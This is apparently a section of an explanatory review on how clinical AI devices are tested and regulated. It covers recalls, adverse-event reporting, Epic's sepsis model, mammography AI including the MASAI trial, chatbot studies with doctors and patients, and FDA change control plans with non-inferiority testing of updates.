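Devices with the strongest kinds of study had about the same recall rate as devices with none. The numbers are tiny, so this doesn't show that trials are useless. It is more likely that makers run prospective studies for certain types of product, and that product type has a large effect on recalls.

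Hardware is the clearest example. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device and 2.1% of those that are software alone. A scanner can overheat or have a faulty cable, and a study of its software's accuracy would prevent neither. If 60% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 10% of those with one, their recall rates would be about 8.1% and 3.1% even if studies made no difference. Those rates are close to the real figures.

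Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, many other characteristics, and time on the market, since devices cleared earlier have had longer to be recalled. After these adjustments, most of the threefold gap disappeared. For a typical product with no reported safety problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Devices whose documents left it unclear whether there had been a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

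Ren and colleagues nonetheless conclude that missing information is associated with a higher risk of recall. They had decided to count an association if their model gave it at least an 80% probability, which is a fairly loose standard. But the model may also understate a real effect, because it adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after sale, and poor testing could lead to recalls by causing those problems.

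Recalls were also concentrated among publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but had 92% of the recall events and nearly 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Large companies also have staff to handle complaints, and they sell more units, so more users can notice a fault. A start-up whose product runs in three hospitals might never discover the same fault. Ren and colleagues' model does not include company type, so it cannot settle the matter.

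### Errors that nobody reports

A recall depends on someone noticing a problem. Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns of problems mainly through MAUDE, a database of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions reported by makers, hospitals and others. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 cleared AI devices. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are dangerous. MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, and the two makers may be more careful about reporting.

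The reports contain little detail. None of the 943 included the event's location, and about a third had no date. Two described a death, but in both cases the caller said the device was not involved.

The larger difficulty is that the form covers malfunctions, and an AI error often isn't one. Even an accurate image reader misses some ill patients, and any extra misses look just like the expected ones. Babic and colleagues list several problems that don't fit the usual idea of a malfunction, including drift and poor performance in particular groups of patients.

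Ren and colleagues' data show that the databases give little warning. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 devices, by company and device name, and found 826 of them in neither. Yet makers had recalled 22 of those 826, half of all the recalled devices.

A large number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. Acclarent's TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before the company added machine learning in 2021. It has since received at least 100. Two stroke victims in Texas have sued, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. In Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery,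 Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent, responds that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong, and that no evidence links the AI to any injury. The FDA does not determine the cause of the events in these reports. An outsider cannot tell whether the system became more dangerous without knowing how many operations used it before and after 2021.

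### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of clinical AI involves a sepsis model that never went through premarket review. Epic Systems, which sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It reads patients' records every 15 minutes and scores their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which checked the scores Epic's model gave in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic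 had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from what Epic trained the model to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model gets credit for flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

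Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC. Epic's better point was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That could be valuable, though staff would have had to deal with 38 flagged stays for each such patient.

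The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that the study associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An increase in diagnoses of milder cases could explain that reduction, so the result is weak evidence that the model saved lives.

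Later work mostly supported the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. In 2024, another Michigan study tested whether the model's predictions simply reflected doctors' suspicions. The model scored 87% on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the last figure as no better than a coin toss.

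In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new one in shadow deployment at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

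| Study | Version | Stays or visits | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new version was more accurate than the old one at all four health systems. But most of its alarms are still false, and the high AUC figures make it look better than it is. About two-thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.85 under one official definition and 0.94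 under another.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another reason for caution. On 31,951 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.86 when they used the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began, as most studies do. The AUC was 0.62 when they judged every score separately, which is closer to how a nurse sees the scores during a shift.

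Wong and colleagues did not aim to measure whether fewer patients died. They report that more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version of the model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. No regulator had authorised the model, and the published results did not oblige any hospital to turn it off.

### Would trials before sale have reduced harm?

No survey of AI devices compares products that went through a trial before sale with similar products that did not, so nobody can use these surveys to calculate how many injuries such trials would prevent. But the evidence suggests which kinds of test would have caught which problems.

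The Michigan researchers found the Epic model's poor accuracy without a randomised trial, using only stored scores, a sensible definition of sepsis and a rule to ignore any score that came too late. An independent team could have done the same work at a few hospitals before hundreds of others adopted the model. Requiring this sort of test would be cheap, and the case for it is strong.

Trials would do less about the software and hardware faults behind many recalls. Regulators could address those faults better with engineering tests and faster reporting once a product is in use.

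The best argument for trials that measure patient outcomes is that recalls do not identify products that work as designed but help nobody. Only a comparison of patients treated with and without a product can show whether it helps, and nearly all authorised AI devices have no such comparison on the public record.

Researchers disagree about when makers should have to test a device prospectively. Lee and colleagues suggest either a prospective evaluation before clearance or a temporary clearance that lapses if the maker does not confirm the device's results. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and, after clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. For a sepsis alert, 2,000 would probably be too few, since even the simplest trial in the earlier example needed about 9,400.

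## Does an accurate system help patients?

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart. Cardiologists associated these beats with sudden death, and in the 1980s they had drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, and about 75% had enough of their extra beats suppressed, as measured by a heart monitor, to enter the randomised comparison.

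Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to one of them died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

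An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have seen roughly one extra death over ten months, among people who were already seriously ill. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups.

The trial's result was clear, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it too broadly by withholding flecainide from people with other heart conditions, who had not been in the trial.

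### From a right answer to a better outcome

An accuracy score is a surrogate endpoint in the same way as a count of extra heartbeats. For an accurate system to help a patient, several other things have to go right:

1. The clinic can supply data the software is able to read.
2. The output is correct for this clinic's patients.
3. It arrives while there is still time to act.
4. The person who receives it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.
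5. That person then does something they would not have done anyway.
6. The patient actually gets the treatment.
7. The treatment does more good than harm for the kind of patient the software finds.

A study on stored data tests only how accurately the software reads images, and only for the patients in those data. Suppose 100 people with sight-threatening eye disease visit a clinic that uses software to read eye photographs. Staff get a readable photograph of 80 and send the other 20 home. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 72, and 60% of those travel to a specialist, which leaves about 43 who might be treated. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would bring the total to about 46. Raising attendance to 80% instead would bring it to about 58.

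Fosset and colleagues write that good benchmark scores have rarely led to better patient outcomes or smoother work when researchers tested predictive models prospectively.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google developed software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health to study it in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what researchers found by watching and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics. Local conditions affected the software's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Some rooms were too bright for good retinal photographs, and the software rejected images below its quality standard. Patients whose images were rejected could face a long trip to a specialist, whether or not they had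 the disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* calls this one of the first published studies of its kind, and says such research helps developers understand how an algorithm might hinder diagnosis. A test on good existing photographs would not have revealed any of these problems.

A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and found that the software was right about vision-threatening disease 94.7% of the time. Accuracy can be misleading when most patients are healthy. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that if 5% of records show a condition, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. The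 Thai researchers therefore also measured sensitivity and specificity.

The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), some because of poor vision or unreadable images. Retina specialists checked every photograph, which protected patients but makes it hard to know what would happen without it. The study also had no group screened without the software. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the software was accurate but lists several questions about care that the study left open, such as whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to keep their referral appointments.

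### Computer-aided mammography

Breast screening provides a longer record of what happens when a system for reading images enters routine use because of its accuracy. In June 1998, the FDA (1998) approved the ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system made by R2 Technology that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. The agency said the system could reduce the number of women diagnosed late because someone had missed an abnormality. The evidence consisted largely of promising results on sets of test mammograms.

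ImageChecker went through full premarket approval (*R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation*, Diagnostic Imaging, 1998), but even that process did not include showing that radiologists in ordinary practice would find more cancers with it.

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the technology in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The cost exceeded $400 million a year. Meanwhile, researchers were comparing mammograms read with and without it.

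| Period | Comparison | Sensitivity without and with the software | Women called back without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | Seven centres, before and after adopting it | 80.4% and 84.0% (could be chance) | 10.1% and 13.2% |
| 1998–2006 | 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used it | No change | 8.4% and 8.9% |
| 2003–2009 | 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists | 87.3% and 85.3% (could be chance) | 9.1% and 8.7% |

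After adopting the software, radiologists at the seven centres in the first study called back about 31 more women per 1,000 and performed 20% more biopsies. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. NEJM Clinician's summary of the figures for 1998 to 2006 also reports more callbacks with no gain in sensitivity. By the third study, digital images had replaced film and radiologists had had years to get used to the software's marks, but it still did not help them find more cancers.

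None of these studies was randomised, so the women who had computer-aided readings may have differed from those who did not. Differences in skill between radiologists could also have affected the results. The third study partly accounted for this by looking separately at 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software. They were less likely to catch a cancer when they used it. The estimate was imprecise, and these radiologists used the software for most of their readings, so the few they did without it may have been unusual. Still, three large studies with somewhat different methods did not find the benefit that the test-set results had suggested.

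### Trusting the computer too much, or too little

One possible explanation is that radiologists looked less carefully at areas the computer had not marked. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a computer produced it.

Suppose a radiologist and image-reading software that marks suspected cancers examine 1,000 mammograms that contain cancer. The radiologist alone would find 850 of the cancers, and the software alone would find 900. If their mistakes were unrelated, the radiologist would also catch 85 of the 100 cancers the software misses, so together they could find 985. But if the radiologist looks less carefully at unmarked mammograms and catches only 40 of those 100, the total falls to 940. If the radiologist ignores the marks, the total is 850. An accuracy test of the software alone would show it finding 90% of the cancers in all three cases.

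In practice, the best case would be below 985, because a scan that is hard for software to read is often hard for a person too. False marks also take time to dismiss, and a radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a true one.

More accurate software does not necessarily solve this. As errors become rarer, users have fewer reminders that the system can be wrong and less practice at catching its mistakes. This is another reason to compare clinicians with and without the software, as Park and colleagues recommend, instead of comparing the software alone with clinicians.

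### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, as in most European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could safely replace many of the second readings. It used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, whose American predicate chain, described earlier, goes back to a tool for broken bones. The trial randomised 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

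Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before turning on the marks, a sensible precaution against automation bias. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

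The researchers planned three analyses.

| Published | Women analysed | Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first was a safety check. Before the trial, the researchers set a minimum detection rate of three cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the rate was about twice that, with 44% fewer readings, so the trial continued. The minimum was low, since standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but a serious failure would still have fallen below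 it.

In the second analysis, radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for those without it, a 29% increase in the detection rate. False alarms were equally common in both groups. This randomised comparison showed a much better result than computer-aided detection achieved in the United States. Unlike in the American studies, however, the software in MASAI also determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

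Detecting more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never trouble the patient. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead to surgery and other treatment with no benefit. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) therefore examined which kinds of cancer accounted for the increase in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were of the highest grade, and the number of in situ cancers of the lowest grade, which are the least likely to progress, did not increase. This is reassuring, but researchers cannot tell from a tissue sample whether a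 small cancer would ever have done harm.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later, and they tend to be more dangerous. Their rate is closer to what patients care about than the number of cancers found at screening, since a woman with an interval cancer has already had a clear result.

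*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but those numbers were small too.

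Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be chance. This figure looks like a direct measure of benefit, but overdiagnosis can raise it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

- standard reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%
- AI-supported reading: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

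Even if all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen, to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. This case is very unlikely given the kinds of cancer found, but it shows that higher sensitivity does not establish that patients benefited.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard-reading group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Standard reading would probably have found many of the remaining 65 at a later screening. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening, and the women may have benefited from earlier treatment. If both groups have the same number of cancers at that screening, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

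None of the three reports shows whether fewer women died of breast cancer. But they are strong evidence that, in a setting like this one, Transpara can replace almost half of the readings without making screening less safe. That is valuable where breast radiologists are scarce, even if survival stays the same. The setting was fairly narrow, since all the mammograms came from one make of machine and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. In countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to replace. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening.

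### Doctors and patients with chatbots

Language models have had fewer tests of this kind. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reviewed their notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later examined a sample of records judged that clinicians with the assistant had made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The study is more informative than one with invented cases because it took place during real visits. But errors in a record are still a surrogate for patients' health, and the study did not establish that patients recovered better.

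Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which members of the public read a description of a medical problem and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, and the comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full description, the models usually named a relevant condition on their own. People who used the models named one far less often, and no more often than the comparison group. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms when describing the problem, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

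Both studies used a model from 2024. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with doctors. NOHARM is a set of 100 cases, each with ten variants, based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of doctors rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A language model then checked every answer against those ratings, and it agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

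In April 2026, 101 American generalist doctors each answered six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, consult GPT-5.4 for another two, and use anything they liked for the last two. Each doctor worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between doctors did not distort the comparison. Doctors wrote better plans when they could use AI, but they scored below many AI systems working alone and often left out good advice the assistant had given them. Adding all of the assistant's recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the assistant achieved.

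The problem in this experiment was mostly that doctors relied too little on the AI, although Wu and colleagues also warn about automation bias. Some doctors who could have used the AI never did, and those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. The two problems need different remedies, because training doctors to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias but make them ignore even more good advice.

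The scoring may exaggerate how much the doctors missed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may take for granted and not write down. The study also assumes that a plan that scores well is better for the patient. This is probably true, but the study did not test it, because no patient received any of this care.

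The same work measured how often AI advice could do severe harm if someone followed it as a complete plan. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems. Whether an imperfect assistant is safe enough therefore depends on what care the patient would get without it. For someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, even a mediocre system might be an improvement.

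People using GPT-4o did no better than the comparison group in the Oxford trial, while in another study doctors using GPT-5.4 did better than doctors without AI. The newer model may not be the only reason, since doctors know which details to mention and can recognise a good suggestion. In both studies, however, AI alone outperformed people using it. Later models will probably make fewer errors, but a better answer doesn't help a user who overlooks it. Each new model therefore needs to be tested with users to find out whether the gap between AI alone and people using it has closed.

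### How little of the research tests care

Few studies of medical language models have a randomised, controlled or prospective design. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) classified 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 and found only 296 (2.5%) with such a design, including 84 randomised trials. The total includes reviews and commentaries, which makes the share look smaller. But randomised studies that use written cases instead of patients also count towards the 296, so the share that tests real care is probably lower still.

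The gap was especially wide for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with less supervision. Seven of the 678 publications about them used one of the stronger study designs.

Trials also tended to test old models. Among randomised trials that named their model, the median model had been released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version clearly enough to identify the system tested. Hospitals may have trouble applying such a result even to the product tested.

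Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials more to researchers' choice of model than to the time a trial takes. In 62% of the trials, the model belonged to a family that its maker had stopped updating. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other designs. This comparison included only 22 trials and may understate the effect of time. If a team started with a current model and its maker stopped updating the family before the trial finished, the analysis would count the model as discontinued and leave the trial out of the comparison.

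### When accuracy may be enough

Running a large outcome trial for every product would be wasteful. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease helps, and new software finds the same patients as the existing test, the trial results apply to them too. Trials have already shown that treating diabetic eye disease can save sight, for example, so the maker of software that reads retinal photographs needs to show only that the software identifies the same disease at the same stage as a specialist would, and that clinics can use it properly. If the software also costs less or gives fewer false alarms, patients may benefit even if it is no more sensitive.

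Whether an accurate system helps patients depends on the treatment it leads to. In the 1980s, doctors used encainide to suppress extra heartbeats, but the drug could kill patients. A perfectly accurate detector of extra heartbeats could have led doctors to give encainide to more patients, and more of them would have died.

Accuracy is also weaker evidence of benefit when the new software finds more patients than the old test. Suppose the old test finds 800 of 1,000 people with a disease, and trials have shown that treating those 800 prevents many deaths. New software finds 900. If the additional 100 have a very mild form, perhaps two of them would die without treatment. A treatment that halves that risk would save one, but if it seriously injures three in every 100 people, it would injure three of them. These extra patients may therefore be worse off for being found. Trials of the treatment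 don't show whether they are, because the trials enrolled people whose disease the old test could detect.

| Use of the software | Is accuracy likely to be enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads retinal photographs in place of a specialist, at the same threshold | Often, if clinics can take good photographs and patients reach treatment | It finds the same patients, and treatment works |
| Finds cancers that radiologists would miss | No | Some of the additional cancers may be harmless |
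| Marks a scan that a radiologist also reads | No | The marks may change how carefully the radiologist looks |
| Warns staff about sepsis | No | It helps only if it prompts treatment that staff would not have given in time |
| Advises patients or doctors in conversation | No | Users may leave out facts, ignore good advice or accept bad advice |

A "no" in the table does not always call for a trial that counts deaths. For software that marks scans, researchers could start by comparing how many cancers radiologists find with and without it in ordinary practice. Such a comparison would have exposed the weakness of computer-aided detection before it was used on three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. Ruling out overdiagnosis is harder because it takes years of follow-up.

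MASAI suggests that such trials can be fairly easy to run inside an existing service. The hospitals' image system automatically assigned each mammogram to a group, the women attended their usual screening, and only 172 declined to take part. Enrolment took 20 months, but the interval-cancer results took another three years and apply to a version of the software that already existed in April 2021.

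## How can a product that keeps changing be approved?

The Swedish mammography trial reported its main result on an old version of Transpara. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because patients take the same molecule after approval that researchers gave in the trial. A drug's surroundings can change, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, but its maker cannot sell a different molecule under the old approval. Makers of clinical AI may want to make a similar change every few months. The new version may well be better, in which case holding it back harms patients, but a trial of the old version does not show that the new one is better.

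### Four kinds of change

An AI product's performance can change for four reasons, two of which involve no change to the software. The table includes products built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company.

| What changes | Example | What prompts a new check |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model | A company adds 50,000 scans to its training data | The maker has to decide whether the change needs FDA review |
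| A supplier replaces the foundation model underneath | The company that runs a language model moves its customers to a new version | Possibly nothing, unless the supplier tells the maker or the maker's own tests reveal it |
| Patients or equipment change | A hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients | Nothing automatic |
| Users change how they rely on it | Nurses stop opening alarms after months of false ones | Nothing automatic |

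Device quality rules require a maker to verify a product again when it changes the design. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may drift without a distinct design change. The rules also don't require a maker to verify simpler software again when only its patients or users change.

If a laboratory replaces an analyser with one that reads slightly higher, a sepsis alert that uses the result may score every patient as sicker. The mix of patients can also change. If the share who are ill fell from 5% to 2%, the ward alert in the first example would be as sensitive as before, but about 16% of its alarms would be right instead of 32%. Changes in medical practice can alter what the data mean. If more patients take drugs that slow the heart, a normal pulse becomes weaker evidence that someone is well.

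Changes in how people use the software can affect results as much as changes to the software itself. If automation bias grows over the years, radiologists will catch fewer of the cancers that image-reading software misses, and retesting the software would not detect the decline.

Researchers have studied these effects less than their importance warrants. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for evidence on how clinical AI fares after development. They found 18 studies or reports, only some of which followed systems in live use.

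### Reviewing changes in advance

By default, a maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Review typically takes about five months, so a company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last one.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review future changes to a device together with the device itself. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, and the first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress explicitly authorized them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained what a plan for an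 AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

One of the hypothetical examples in the 2024 text is software that reads heart and blood pressure signals in an intensive care unit and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan would have three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each change it intends to make, in this case retraining on more data. It also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
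2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains where new data will come from, how it will keep test data away from the developers, what will trigger retraining, what result counts as a pass, and how it will tell users about an update.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can retrain the model, test it and release an update that passes, without a new submission. The maker has to keep records and revise the label. The plan should also commit the maker to recording any update that fails and not releasing it.

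The permission covers only the changes and methods described in the plan. If retraining unexpectedly enabled the intensive care software to predict instability before it begins, the maker would need a new submission to claim this, because the plan covered only detection. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but also needs a new submission, because it has to use a different method to establish the right answers for its test. If a company departs from its plan without a new submission, its device generally becomes illegal to sell.

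Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%), 15 of them in radiology. Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has since been updated under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used in retraining. Researchers also checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

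### When is an update good enough?

That subgroup check is a non-inferiority test. Researchers choose a margin in advance, which limits how much sensitivity the update can lose. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity and accept the update only if the loss at the lower end of the interval, if any, is smaller than the margin.

The most efficient method is to run both versions on the same *n* patients who have the condition. If *b* is the number only the old version finds, and *c* is the number only the new version finds, then:

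change in sensitivity = (c − b) ÷ n

lower limit = change − 1.96 × √[b + c − (c − b)² ÷ n] ÷ n

Suppose the intensive care alarm has a sensitivity of 90%, and the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points. Among 1,000 patients who became unstable, the original catches 900 and the update catches 890. The original catches 40 patients that the update misses, and the update catches 30 that the original misses. Sensitivity changes by −1 point, with a lower confidence limit of −2.6, so the update passes. With the same proportions but only 400 patients, the lower limit would be −3.6 and the update would fail, because the maker, as in drug approval, has to show that the loss is within the allowed margin.

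A three-point loss would mean 30 more missed patients in every 1,000, which makes sense only if something else improves. In the FDA's example, the maker must also show a significant drop in false alarms.

Small losses can add up even when each one passes, as they can along a chain of 510(k) predicates. In the table, the alarm loses one point with every update. The maker compares the two versions on 1,000 unstable patients each time, and the newer version always finds 30 patients that the older one missed.

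| Version | Sensitivity | Lower limit, compared with the previous version | Lower limit, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 89% | −2.6 (pass) | −2.6 (pass) |
| Update 2 | 88% | −2.6 (pass) | −3.7 (fail) |
| Update 3 | 87% | −2.6 (pass) | −4.9 (fail) |
| Update 10 | 80% | −2.6 (pass) | −12.4 (fail) |

If the maker compares each update only with the previous version, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 80% without any update failing the test. Comparing each update with the original would catch the decline at the second update. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest version. The comparison with the latest version is useful because, if earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 95%, a new one could lower it to 90% and still match the original.

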